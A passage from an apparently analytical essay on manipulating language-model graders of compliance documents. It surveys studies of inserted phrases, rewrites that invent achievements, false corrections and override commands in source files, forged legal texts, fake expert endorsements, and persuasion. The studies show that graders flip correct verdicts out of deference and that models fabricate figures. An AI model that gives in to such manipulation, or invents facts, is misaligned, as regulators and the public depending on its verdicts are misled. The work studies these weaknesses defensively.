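The design gives firms another way to game the check, because inserted phrases can directly raise a keyword count. A firm that adds enough of them might push its score above 0.6 and pass without the language model assessing the promotion. If the score stays inside the band, the promotion goes to the model, which the same phrases can also sway.

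### A deception rate for each principle

Sarkar's main proposal is that anyone who uses a grader for this kind of regulation should report, separately for each principle,

deception rate = wrong verdicts on manipulated texts ÷ all manipulated texts

With the reconstructed counts, the rate is 11 in 15 (73%) for the Consumer Duty and 1 in 13 (8%) for "fair, clear and not misleading". Pooling them gives 12 in 28 (43%), which is far from both. A firm that knew the separate rates would put its effort into the Duty, so the regulator needs to know them too.

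The pass rate after phrases are added would mean more alongside the pass rate for the same promotions without them. Otherwise, the phrases seem to cause passes that a lenient grader would have given anyway. The rate also applies only to the phrases tested, which Sarkar took from the method's own list of samples. The language model in the cascade has that list in its prompt, so a firm that had to guess the wording might do worse. But Sarkar wants the list to be public so that people can contest it, and publishing it would give every firm the phrases that work.

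Sarkar also recommends periodic human review, and holds that no method with a substantial deception rate should be the only first-line assessor.

### From "fair" to "adequate"

Rules for AI developers also use evaluative terms, such as "adequate" human oversight or "appropriate" testing, which a grader has to interpret just as it does "fair". If the explanation above is right, inserted phrases should work best where a requirement concerns what people do outside the document. An example is "Trained staff review every high-risk decision", which is much like the sentence about absorbing a total loss. Inserted phrases should work less well where the document contains evidence against them. For instance, the SafeRoute excerpt's own figures on bias would contradict a sentence calling its data representative.

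Sarkar's results come from short promotions, two British principles and an open model that is now well behind the best ones. They don't show whether adding three phrases would affect how a model grades long technical documentation, or whether a current model would credit those phrases without evidence.

AIReg-Bench would be good for testing whether added compliance phrases raise graders' scores. A researcher could add phrases about oversight to excerpts that the legal experts had marked as non-compliant, have the experts score them again without knowing which ones had changed, and run the graders on both versions. If only the graders' scores rose, the graders would have credited wording that trained readers did not. If the experts' scores rose too, the experts would have believed the same unverifiable claims, and a better grader would not help unless it had access to the developer's records.

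## Company disclosures written for machine readers

Sarkar's manipulated promotions came from an experiment. The filings that American public companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, are better evidence that companies themselves write for software. Investors were using programs to analyse those filings long before today's language models existed, and *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) traced how companies changed their writing in response. The filings inform investors, and the programs don't judge compliance, but the incentive is much the same because a company gains when a program reads its text favourably.

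### Counting the machine readers

The SEC publishes company filings on its EDGAR website, and its public logs of who downloaded what run from 2003 to mid-2017. Cao and colleagues counted a visitor as a machine if its internet address downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day or if the logs identified it as a web crawler. They looked only at downloads of annual and quarterly reports in the week after publication.

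Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. A download doesn't prove that a program analysed the text, but five of the ten heaviest machine downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, which trade on this sort of analysis.

For each new filing, Cao and colleagues estimated expected machine readership from machine downloads of the same company's filings over the previous four quarters. They then scored how easily a program could process the file, based on how cleanly tables separate from text, how easily numbers can be extracted, whether tables have proper headings and cells, whether the filing is self-contained, and how many unusual characters it has. Filings with an expected machine readership one standard deviation higher were 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations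 easier to process. Other downloads, presumably by people, showed no such link, so a tendency for popular companies to produce tidier files doesn't fully explain the result.

This seems harmless and even welcome, since it spares companies the undeserved losses that unreadable files caused with Bhaladhare's audit agent.

### Words that companies stopped using

The second finding is closer to gaming. For years, programs measured the tone of a report by counting its negative words, often using a Harvard dictionary compiled for general English. That dictionary lists "liability" as negative, although it is a routine accounting term. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which became the leading list for such programs. Any company could then look up which words the programs would count as negative.

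Cao and colleagues compared companies with many and few machine readers before and after the list came out. In its simplest form, the comparison is

effect = (change at companies with many machine readers) − (change at companies with few)

After 2011, each standard-deviation increase in machine readership was associated with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of listed negative words, which averaged 1.63%. In a 30,000-word report, that drop amounts to about 30 of roughly 490 such words. The words companies dropped most included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined", "late" and "alleged".

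Several findings suggest that the list caused the change. Word use at the companies with the most and the fewest machine readers followed parallel trends until 2010 and clearly diverged only after 2011. Words that were negative only in the Harvard dictionary did not become rarer at companies with many machine readers. If anything, they became slightly more common, which would be expected if writers were swapping listed words for synonyms. Companies about to raise money cut the listed words more, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less.

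Companies had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded, which could also explain the result. Cao and colleagues therefore controlled for forced departures of chief executives, restatements of accounts and restructurings, and the result held. Some companies could have reacted early, because a draft of Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, but that would make a break in 2011 less sharp rather than create one.

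A more serious problem is that machines more often read disclosures from large companies with volatile shares, and something else may have changed for those companies around the same time. To explain the result, that change would have to discourage the listed words but not the Harvard ones, and it is hard to think of a good candidate. The causal interpretation is therefore fairly convincing, although the exact size of the effect is less certain.

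The list's negative words also predicted share returns less well after 2011, which fits Goodhart's law. But published trading signals tend to weaken anyway because traders start to act on them, so companies' wording may not be the cause.

A language model would be harder to fool with synonyms than a word counter. Cao and colleagues looked at whether companies responded to BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that reads words in context. Companies with more shareholders who were hiring AI staff afterwards reduced the share of sentences that a financial version of BERT classed as negative. This evidence is weaker because the data leave out 2018 and end in 2019, so they cover only one year after the release. The financial version dates from 2020, so companies can hardly have tested their disclosures on it. They may have been responding to better software in general, or to something unrelated.

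Companies also seem to have privately scored their drafts before today's chatbots existed. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that investor-relations departments ran draft disclosures through algorithms to find the most effective wording. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, had coaching to avoid words that trading programs might pick up.

### Reports for chatbots, and reports by them

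Companies can now buy similar advice about language models, such as *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026) from DFIN, a firm that sells filing services. Some data supports the advice. Euro Security's *Study: AI-optimized reporting* (2026) describes research by universities in St. Pölten and Leipzig and a Viennese consulting agency, which found that annual reports published as web pages appeared in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as PDFs, and that the answers were also more accurate. According to USTP's *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, the St. Pölten university's own account, ChatGPT made over 30% of almost five million automated visits to the reports of five large German companies.

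The research measured which reports a chatbot uses, not whether it rates them favourably. The consulting agency may also profit from the advice, but the finding about file formats is plausible.

Companies also use models to write. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was widespread and more positive than other language. The study also reports that AI-generated language doesn't appear to help managers mislead investors, and that managers with stronger incentives to mislead used less of it. These findings are reassuring about human investors in that period, but they don't show how a language model would grade such text.

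A regulator can't solve the problem by telling its grader to ignore tone altogether. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) finds that the wording of earnings calls contains additional information about how a company is doing, and that analysts use it.

### A hundred climate disclosures, rewritten

Observed behaviour can't show how much a rewrite raises a grader's score, because nobody sees the version the company didn't publish. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) created both versions. They used material from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a climate questionnaire every year and publishes an "A-List" of leaders. Answering is voluntary, but the answers resemble compliance documents because companies respond to set questions and CDP scores the answers against a published method.

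Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to grade the 2022 answers of 1,416 European companies to two questions about emission targets and progress. Of these companies, 147 were on the A-List. In the prompt, they asked the model to consider accuracy, specificity, completeness and clarity, and to disregard length and greenwashing (making a company look greener than it is).

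For absolute scoring, the researchers gave the model one sample answer worth a 5 and used the probabilities it assigned to each mark:

score = sum over the marks 1 to 5 of (mark × probability of that mark)

A model that is 70% likely to give a 3 and 30% likely to give a 4 produces a score of 3.3. Pairwise scoring compared each answer with 24 others picked at random and took its average chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Both methods generally scored A-List companies higher than the rest.

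Then they picked 100 companies that were not on the A-List and had the same model rewrite their answers. They told the model that the company wanted to be on the list and asked for greener wording, but also for more specificity, clarity and completeness, which the grading prompt rewarded. The model therefore had much of the rubric when it rewrote the answers, as any company would if the regulator published it.

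The model wrote three versions of each answer. In the first, it could change anything. In the second, it could not turn planned actions into completed ones or targets into results. In the third, it also had to keep the original word count. The last two columns of the table show the gap between the 100 companies and the A-List, as a share of the whole scale.

| Version | Absolute score (1 to 5) | Pairwise score (0 to 100) | Gap, absolute | Gap, pairwise |
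|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48.2 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and length limits | 3.20 (+0.24) | 50.8 (+2.6) | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy limit only | 3.52 (+0.56) | 58.7 (+10.5) | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| No limits | 3.59 (+0.63) | 61.8 (+13.6) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to cut its coolers' use of refrigeration gas by 25%. With both limits, the model did little more than correct the English. With only the accuracy limit, it added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies", which the original never mentioned. With no limits, it made up a figure, writing that "we have successfully reduced our refrigeration gas consumption by 10%".

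The accuracy limit didn't work reliably. Chuang and colleagues found invented percentages and actions in several answers that were supposed to respect it. The limit forbade turning plans into achievements but didn't forbid adding new claims. The rise of 0.56 therefore overstates what honest rewriting can do. The figure of 0.24 is a better guide, because the versions written under both limits seemed to contain the fewest inventions.

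### Why modest rises nearly closed the gap

Chuang and colleagues call the grader quite robust as long as the rewrites stay roughly truthful. Even with no limits on the rewrites, no answer rose from 1 to 4, or from 30 to 80 in pairwise scoring. Under absolute scoring, however, the gap between the leaders and the rewritten laggards fell from 0.17 to 0.02.

Both findings are correct, and the way the gap is measured explains how. The researchers used the earth mover's distance, which is how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. They expressed it as a share of the scale. A scale from 1 to 5 is four points long, so

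original gap ≈ 0.17 × 4 = 0.68 points

gap left after a rise of 0.63 points ≈ 0.05 points, or about 0.01 of the scale

This is close to the reported 0.02. A rise of 0.63 is modest on a five-point scale, but the leaders had started only about 0.68 points ahead. Most answers had scored around 3 or 4, so only a small part of the scale separated good companies from mediocre ones. A regulator should therefore compare any rise with the usual difference between good and bad documents rather than with the length of the scale.

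Pairwise scoring was more resistant to rewriting than absolute scoring. With no limits, rewriting closed about two thirds of the gap under pairwise scoring and nearly nine tenths under absolute scoring. With both limits, it closed a quarter and about a third, respectively. But the gap shrank by roughly the same amount under either method, so pairwise scoring did better mainly because it separated the groups more widely from the start.

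Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite with chatbot answers, where changing the style swayed pairwise verdicts more. Climate answers may differ so much in substance that style decides fewer comparisons. The two studies' texts and models are too different to draw a general rule from either study.

Only the weaker companies' answers were rewritten. The leaders would probably gain less from rewriting, since answers that started between 1 and 2 improved the most, by up to about two points, while most rewritten answers ended up no higher than about 4 wherever they had started. Under pairwise scoring, each win is another company's loss, so the average would return to 50 if every company rewrote its answers. A company that kept its own plain text while the others rewrote theirs would fall in the ranking.

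The ceiling at about 4 would protect a regulator only if its pass mark were higher than that. With no limits, 55% of the answers gained at least half a point. If the pass mark were 3.5, a gain of that size would be enough for any company that started at 3 to pass.

Part of the gain may come from length. On average, an answer gained 0.125 points for every 10% of extra text. To test this, Chuang and colleagues doubled the length of the original answers by repeating them, and most scores fell slightly. They conclude that the added content raised the scores, not the length itself. They are probably right that length alone didn't raise the scores, but the test doesn't rule out an effect from padding, because a grader can easily detect a repeated paragraph and still give credit for new filler.

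### How much the experiment can prove

The same small model wrote and graded the rewrites, so it may have scored its own style more highly. Nobody knows how much of the rise would remain with a different grader, or with a current model in either role. A more capable model might discount the padding when grading, but it would also write more convincing text.

The A-List is also a rough standard, because CDP bases it on dozens of questions and Chuang and colleagues graded only two. Some of the 100 companies may have answered those two well but missed the list for other reasons. The original gap would then look smaller than it should, which would make it easier to close.

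Most importantly, no expert scored the rewritten answers. If an expert would also have given the clearer versions another 0.24 points, the grader was correct to raise their scores. But some rewrites clearly didn't deserve a higher score, because even under both limits the model sometimes replaced useful information with platitudes or turned a clear description into dense jargon that was harder for a person to read.

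Chuang and colleagues argue that nobody should expect the grader to tell real achievements from invented ones, since company officers have to sign the disclosures. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on the score, because the false 10% reduction still counts towards it until somebody checks.

### True facts in a flattering order

A company could try to stop its writing model from inventing facts by giving it a fixed set and checking that they all appear in the draft. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested what models do with the facts in that case. Each of its 160 scenarios contains six made-up facts about something like a pension fund or a health plan, three favourable and three unfavourable. A model writes a short summary for someone who has to make a decision, once under neutral instructions and once as the employee of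 an organisation with a goal, such as enrolling more families in the plan. The instructions never ask it to mislead anyone.

Across 12 model set-ups, the goal changed how the models presented facts but hardly affected which facts they included. The share of unfavourable facts included fell from 99.6% to 98.5%.

To measure order, Giannouris and colleagues paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and checked which came first. The goal raised the share of pairs with the favourable fact first by about 11 percentage points on average. To measure framing, a judge model scored each statement of a fact +1 if the wording favoured the organisation's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one statement in five moving from neutral to favourable. The shift in framing was significant in all 12 set-ups, ranging from 0.15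 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.30 for DeepSeek v4 with reasoning switched on. More reasoning or a larger model didn't reliably reduce the distortion.

In one scenario, a family could have to pay up to $8,900 a year under a health plan. Given the enrolment goal, the model changed this to "just $8,900" and put the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network under the heading "Emergency safety net". It also went beyond polishing, as in the peer-review rewrites, by inventing the claim that the restriction kept premiums low.

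People noticed the difference in the worst cases. Two annotators each read the 25 most distorted pairs of summaries and the 25 least distorted, without knowing which summary in each pair had been written with a goal. In 56% of their judgements on the most distorted pairs, and 14% on the least distorted, they named the goal-driven summary as the one that gave a better impression than the facts justified.

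Giannouris and colleagues did not have a model grade the summaries, so their results don't show that this kind of shading raises a score. The rewritten scientific papers in Li and colleagues' study suggest that it can. Checks that look only for missing or false facts, and completeness scores like the one in *AI Transparency Atlas*, would mostly fail to detect the shading because the summaries kept nearly everything.

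Shading may be weaker in compliance documents. Most of the models showed almost no shading in the legal scenarios, perhaps because legal writing is normally cautious, but much more in the scenarios about media, workplaces and finance. A technical file for a regulator probably resembles the legal scenarios. A model card is partly an advertisement, so a model may treat it more like a sales brochure.

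The results also make it harder to infer bad intent from a slanted disclosure, because an employee who asks a model for a draft that will "support approval" may get a slant without wanting one. Companies can reduce the slant by changing the prompt, though those that benefit from it have no reason to. When Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction to cover all the facts and neither soften nor amplify them, the shift in framing fell from 0.18 to 0.07 with one small model and from 0.23 to 0.09 with another.

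### Rewriting that makes a score fairer

Some of the companies in the climate experiment probably deserved a higher score than their original answers received. Chuang and colleagues found that corrections to grammar, spelling and wording were especially common for companies from non-English-speaking countries. The company with the refrigeration target had a real numerical goal but described it in a sentence that was hard to follow. If a grader marks such an answer down, the score partly reflects the company's English. Correcting only the English then makes the score more accurate, and costs far less than hiring a professional translator.

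This benefit could matter a lot, because large companies have always been able to pay for good writers, and a cheap model gives a small manufacturer much of the same help. A regulator that banned drafting with language models would take that help away and would struggle to enforce the ban.

The average rise of 0.24 under both limits mixes this correction with undeserved gains, such as those from replacing "committed" with "strongly committed". Comparing companies by country could roughly separate the two. If most of the rise comes from better English, companies in Britain and Ireland should gain much less from rewriting than companies elsewhere in Europe. If they gain about as much, the grader is mostly rewarding polish. Expert scores for both versions would be a more direct test.

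Another option is to grade what a company has done as well as what it writes. *DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a language model to 9,369 annual reports from companies listed in mainland China. The model picked out environmental terms, then classified each as something the company had acted on or only mentioned. *DeepGreen* combined these results with an outside rating of the company's environmental performance to identify greenwashing. Companies it flagged were more likely to receive environmental penalties, although the link was weaker for large companies.

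With a method like this, better English alone should help a company little, because the outside rating doesn't depend on how well the report reads. But the model still has to rely on the report for what the company has done, so an invented 10% reduction would probably count as real action at that stage. Only the outside rating could cast doubt on it.

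## False facts and claims of authority in what the grader reads

The invented 10% cut in refrigeration gas was an ordinary sentence about a company, so a grader that ignored every instruction in the document would still have counted it. Newer models' better resistance to hidden commands therefore protects against only some of the ways an author can mislead them. Several studies from 2026 measured how models handle false facts, claims of authority and skilled argument. None had models grade compliance documents, so their percentages are only a rough guide here.

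### False corrections in industrial records

*When the Spec Sheet Lies*, published in November 2026, directly compares commands and false facts, though its models wrote compliance records rather than grading them. The six tasks included writing hazard summaries for chemicals, quality-control reports, customs classifications and records of how suppliers' quotes met a buyer's requirements. The researchers placed five kinds of manipulation either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and used software to search each output for signs of success. The manipulation worked in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

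The five models varied widely around this average. The attacks succeeded in 84 to 90% of trials on three small open models, 55.8% on GPT-4o and only 10.7% on Claude Sonnet. (The paper calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in its list of models and Sonnet 5 in its results, so it is unclear which version was tested.) Commands to override the original instructions never worked on Claude, but worked in 30% of trials on GPT-4o. Falsification worked in 45% of trials on Claude and in all trials on GPT-4o.

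The 45% success rate for "falsification" covers only inserted text that told the model a piece of information was wrong and needed changing, which made it partly an instruction. A supplier who wanted to lie would just write the false figure in the first place, leaving no correction notice for the model to flag.

However, it combines text in the document with text added to the prompt, which an outside author usually can't change. Across all models and manipulations, the success rate was 57.0% for text in the document and 73.2% for text in the prompt. The published averages imply a gap of about 14 points for falsification alone, so Claude's rate for text in the document may well be below 45%.

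The plausibility of a false claim probably matters too. In one procurement trial, the inserted text was meant to change a quote of $11,040 to one cent. Claude kept the real total and flagged the attempt. A false 5% discount would have been much harder to recognise.

A grader that later reads a record containing a false correction will find the altered figure but not the notice that prompted it. A company that uses a model to draft its technical documentation from suppliers' files could therefore pass on a falsehood without knowing it, and the auditor's model would be less likely to catch it than the company's own.

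### Altered legal texts

A model may follow a false document even when it would have answered correctly without it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered with no text, with the real acts, and with altered versions. The altered versions changed details such as dates, scope or which act takes precedence, but never stated a wrong answer outright. The prompt allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed misleading.

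| Model | Correct, no text | Correct, true text | Correct, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Six of the seven models tested did worse than that with altered text, so the text led them to particular wrong answers. Larger models were no safer. Llama 3.1 8B lost the least accuracy, but it had also gained the least from the true text. When Molfetta and colleagues altered only a fifth of the text, gpt-oss-20b got 35.7% right, well below its score with no text.

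The models' behaviour was somewhat reasonable, because laws change and a model should usually rely on the current text over what it learned in training. But this also makes it liable to accept forged amendments.

An auditor would normally supply the text of the law, so a company could at most misdescribe it in its own document. False claims about the company are a harder problem. Gemini could answer 70.5% of the legal questions from memory and still gave wrong answers when the text contradicted it, and it has no memory of how often a particular company tests its system.

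### Graders that can inspect the evidence

An obvious remedy is to let the grader check the evidence itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested such graders on work done by other AI agents, such as moving database records, sorting files, researching questions online and fixing software. The grader had the full log of the agent's work and could use tools to check the result, for example by querying the database or searching the web. The researchers used the datasets' own automatic checks to determine whether the agent had succeeded.

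Each grader judged about 980 pieces of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added one sentence to the grader's instructions and repeated the process. It said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict to the grader's own, but gave no evidence. The main measure is

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong ÷ verdicts that were correct without the sentence

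| Grader | Accuracy, no sentence | Harmful flips | Accuracy if every false sentence contradicts a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

Adding the sentence took Opus from the most accurate grader to the least accurate. Sonnet looks much steadier, but it had also produced the work being graded in two of the five datasets, which make up over 60% of the items. It may have changed its verdicts less often because it was grading its own work.

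In one example, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the false sentence, the grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work. With it, the grader ran much the same checks, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and then failed the work out of deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, compare pairs of runs like these. The panel judged that in 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, the grader had found the right answer and then abandoned it. The open models more often invented a fault or stopped looking too early.

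Telling the grader to check more thoroughly might not help. Both Claude models flipped somewhat more often in runs where they took more steps, while the open models flipped less often. These correlations are weak and don't show that checking makes a grader worse, since difficult cases may need more steps.

#### Who supposedly said it

The claimed source made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet checked failed work against a fixed list of error types, and an added note claimed that the work contained all of them. The researchers measured the share of previously unmarked error types that Sonnet marked after reading the note. This share was 80% when the note cited a domain expert, 69% for a reviewer, 62% with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier language model. Confident wording also raised the share. With the automated checker as the source, changing "definitely"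 to "possibly" reduced it from 62% to 22%.

A company can easily exploit this. Writing that an independent expert has confirmed its compliance takes no more effort than writing that its own staff believe it complies, and the grader will probably give the expert's view more weight.

The main tests probably overstate what such a sentence could do, because the researchers put it in the grader's own instructions, which a company can't edit. The expert's note had an effect of 77% there, 66% at the end of the user's message, and 43% in the log that the grader was judging. A compliance document could resemble either of the last two cases, since simple set-ups paste the document and the rubric into the same message.

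#### Condemning good work and approving bad work

On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. The rates were 61% and 34% for database work, 50% and 18% for sorting files, 53% and 14% for web research, and 28% and 5% for terminal tasks. For software fixes, false claims of failure overturned 21% and false claims of success 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the software logs contained passing tests, which made it hard to get the grader to change a pass to a fail, or that the models had already seen the tasks in training.

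They don't explain the general pattern. One likely reason is that work passes only if it meets every requirement, so a grader that leans towards failure needs to find only one doubtful point, while a grader that leans towards approval has to excuse every fault. Some of the logs fit this explanation. One grader confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, then failed the work because a few placements were "debatable". Another marked the work as failing a requirement that the task had never included.

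This is mildly good news for auditors, since an audited company wants to pass, and turning a fail into a pass is usually harder than the reverse. Even so, false claims of success overturned between 5% and 36% of correct fail grades, depending on the dataset. Someone who wants a competitor to fail could use the easier direction.

A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut Sonnet's harmful flips by more than two thirds, but it also more than halved the share of Sonnet's mistakes that a correct note fixed. Real outside reviews are often good evidence, so a grader that ignores all of them will make other errors.

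### Skilled arguments in contested cases

A company can also influence a grader by arguing well, without stating anything false. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) extends work the pair first published in April 2026 on models as legal decision-makers. They took 15 cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, having been told to stay faithful to the facts. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. Each read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and the two arguments came from different advocates.

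The advocates argued for either side at random, so each should win about half the time if the quality of the argument doesn't matter. For two advocates who meet n times,

persuadability = |wins of the first − wins of the second| ÷ 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the result is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25, which is how far that advocate's win rate is above one half. Every judge was persuadable to some extent. In the pairing that affected each judge most, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

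A low persuadability score doesn't always mean that a model is a good judge. One set-up of GPT-5 nano was among the least persuadable, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It was apparently hard to persuade because it could barely tell the arguments apart. The best judges on this test, two set-ups of Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11%.

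An audit usually has only one advocate, the company. Suttle and Lillis tested a similar setup in the extended version. A judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the losing side, either in a new prompt or as a reply to its verdict.

| Judge | Changed verdict, fresh prompt | Changed verdict, reply to its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
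| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 93% | 69% |

The second column matters if an auditor lets companies respond to draft findings in the same conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its answer when it read the argument in a fresh prompt, but changed it more than half the time when the argument came as an objection. The compliance tool that dropped its "prohibited" verdict after a user objected behaved the same way. Starting a new conversation for each round of responses would be an easy precaution, at least with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

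These changed verdicts may be reasonable, because appeal judges had disagreed about every case and a good judge should be open to a better argument. It is less clear that the models preferred the legally stronger arguments. Advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the points the real lawyers had made, so legal content had some effect. But two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and neither ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, although the model judges consistently found them the least convincing.

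### Emotional stories and fixed thresholds

Against all this stands a finding from January 2026 that models hardly respond to emotional appeals. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models nine invented cases about loans, hospital triage and appeals against grades. In each case, written rules and the stated facts determined the correct decision. The researchers added either an emotional story or a neutral text of about the same length, and measured

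drift = approval rate with the emotional story − approval rate with the neutral text

Over more than 14,000 responses, the drift was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The effect was about a hundredth of the size usually found in people, though the human figures come from other studies with different cases. When the researchers made the test harder by removing the rules against considering personal stories and placing the story among the facts of the case, the drift was still only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

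A one-line instruction to approve regardless, which the researchers placed before the grader's role in the prompt, raised the approval rate from 34% to 85%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it almost completely. An applicant couldn't write in that part of the prompt, so this doesn't test prompt injection, but it shows that resisting emotion and resisting commands are separate abilities.

One of the loan cases helps reconcile this result with the others. The applicant has a credit score of 672, but the rule requires at least 680. The table shows what happens if a grader applies the rule perfectly.

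| The applicant adds | Grader's decision | Correct for this applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| A story of hardship | Refuse | Yes |
| An instruction to approve | Refuse | Yes |
| A false score of 700 | Approve | No |

A rule-following grader should not change its decision because of a hardship story, which leaves the score at 672, but it should if the score becomes 700. Chun and Elkins included such changes to check that the models could reverse a decision when the facts required it, and in the loan and triage cases they did so at least 97% of the time. The new score was part of the case in that check, but the prompt would look the same if the applicant had made it up, so a grader that applies the rule more faithfully is also more reliably fooled by a false score.

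The legal cases also differ in that no threshold settles them. The judge has to weigh reasons, and an argument can supply reasons without changing any fact. Chun and Elkins saw a hint of this in three vaguer cases. In the one about whether a student had made "substantial progress", the drift was 8.2 points, although the confidence interval included zero. Rules for AI developers use words like "adequate" and "appropriate", which are closer to "substantial progress" than to a credit score, so the loan result may not apply to those rules.

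### Ignoring commands and accepting facts

A company has no legitimate reason to give the grader instructions in a compliance document, so a developer can train a model to disregard every instruction it contains without disadvantaging honest companies. Models still sometimes follow such instructions, but Claude's record of resisting override commands suggests that they can become very good at disregarding them.

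No similar rule exists for facts, because a grader that disregarded every factual claim in a document would have nothing left to grade. It has to accept some claims, but it can reject one that contradicts another part of the document, lacks support the rubric requires, or is as implausible as the one-cent quote. Better models should catch more of these, which would force authors to make their false claims plausible and consistent.

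But no improvement in the model can let it tell a true document from a false one when the wording and context are identical. Suppose two companies submit the same document, which says that trained staff can stop the system at any time. This is true at one company, but at the other nobody has the training or the authority. In the earlier formula R = P(X, C), the document X and the context C are the same for both companies, so their scores can differ only by chance. Whether the grader passes both or fails both, it is wrong about one of them.

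A grader can tell the two apart only with information from outside the document, such as staff records or a test of the stop procedure. Even that isn't always enough, because Brown and colleagues' graders had that kind of evidence and some still preferred the word of an expert who didn't exist.

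## Safety reports and safety cases from AI developers

Brown and colleagues' graders could inspect the work they judged. People reading a leading AI developer's safety document mostly can't inspect the evidence behind it, which consists of internal tests, incident logs and models that only staff can use. If companies needed a passing score from a language model on these documents to release a new AI model, a wrong pass could do far more harm than wrongly passing a misleading crypto promotion. There is no such failure to study yet, but human reviewers examined several of these documents closely in 2026, and their findings give a fair idea of what a grader would miss.

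### What developers publish and what depends on it

Unlike a model card, which describes one AI model, a risk report covers everything a developer is running at a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, includes a long section on misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts in ways its developer and users would find unacceptable. It covers models up to 15 July, including an internal one called Model 2 that Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

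OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. The company now requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. A persuasive safety case could therefore affect whether OpenAI releases a model.

Developers write other documents to show how they comply with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has deployed externally. It also applies it to some models it uses only internally, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The legal duties involved differ from those in AIReg-Bench, which concern high-risk uses such as credit scoring.

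AI developers set many of the thresholds in their own risk reports, whereas a law gives the grader a rubric that the developer didn't write. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. In the earlier formula R = P(X, C), the company writes the document X and part of the context C, so the same facts can lead to a different verdict.

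Anthropic disclosed the change, and there may be good reasons for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new wording a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A grader told to apply the current threshold would have no reason to mention the old one.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

The organisation METR evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. In October 2026, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic had shown that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low.

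Anthropic's argument starts from a sum, which Mowshowitz calls an accounting identity:

risk = sum over kinds of misalignment of (probability × expected harm × share of harm not prevented)

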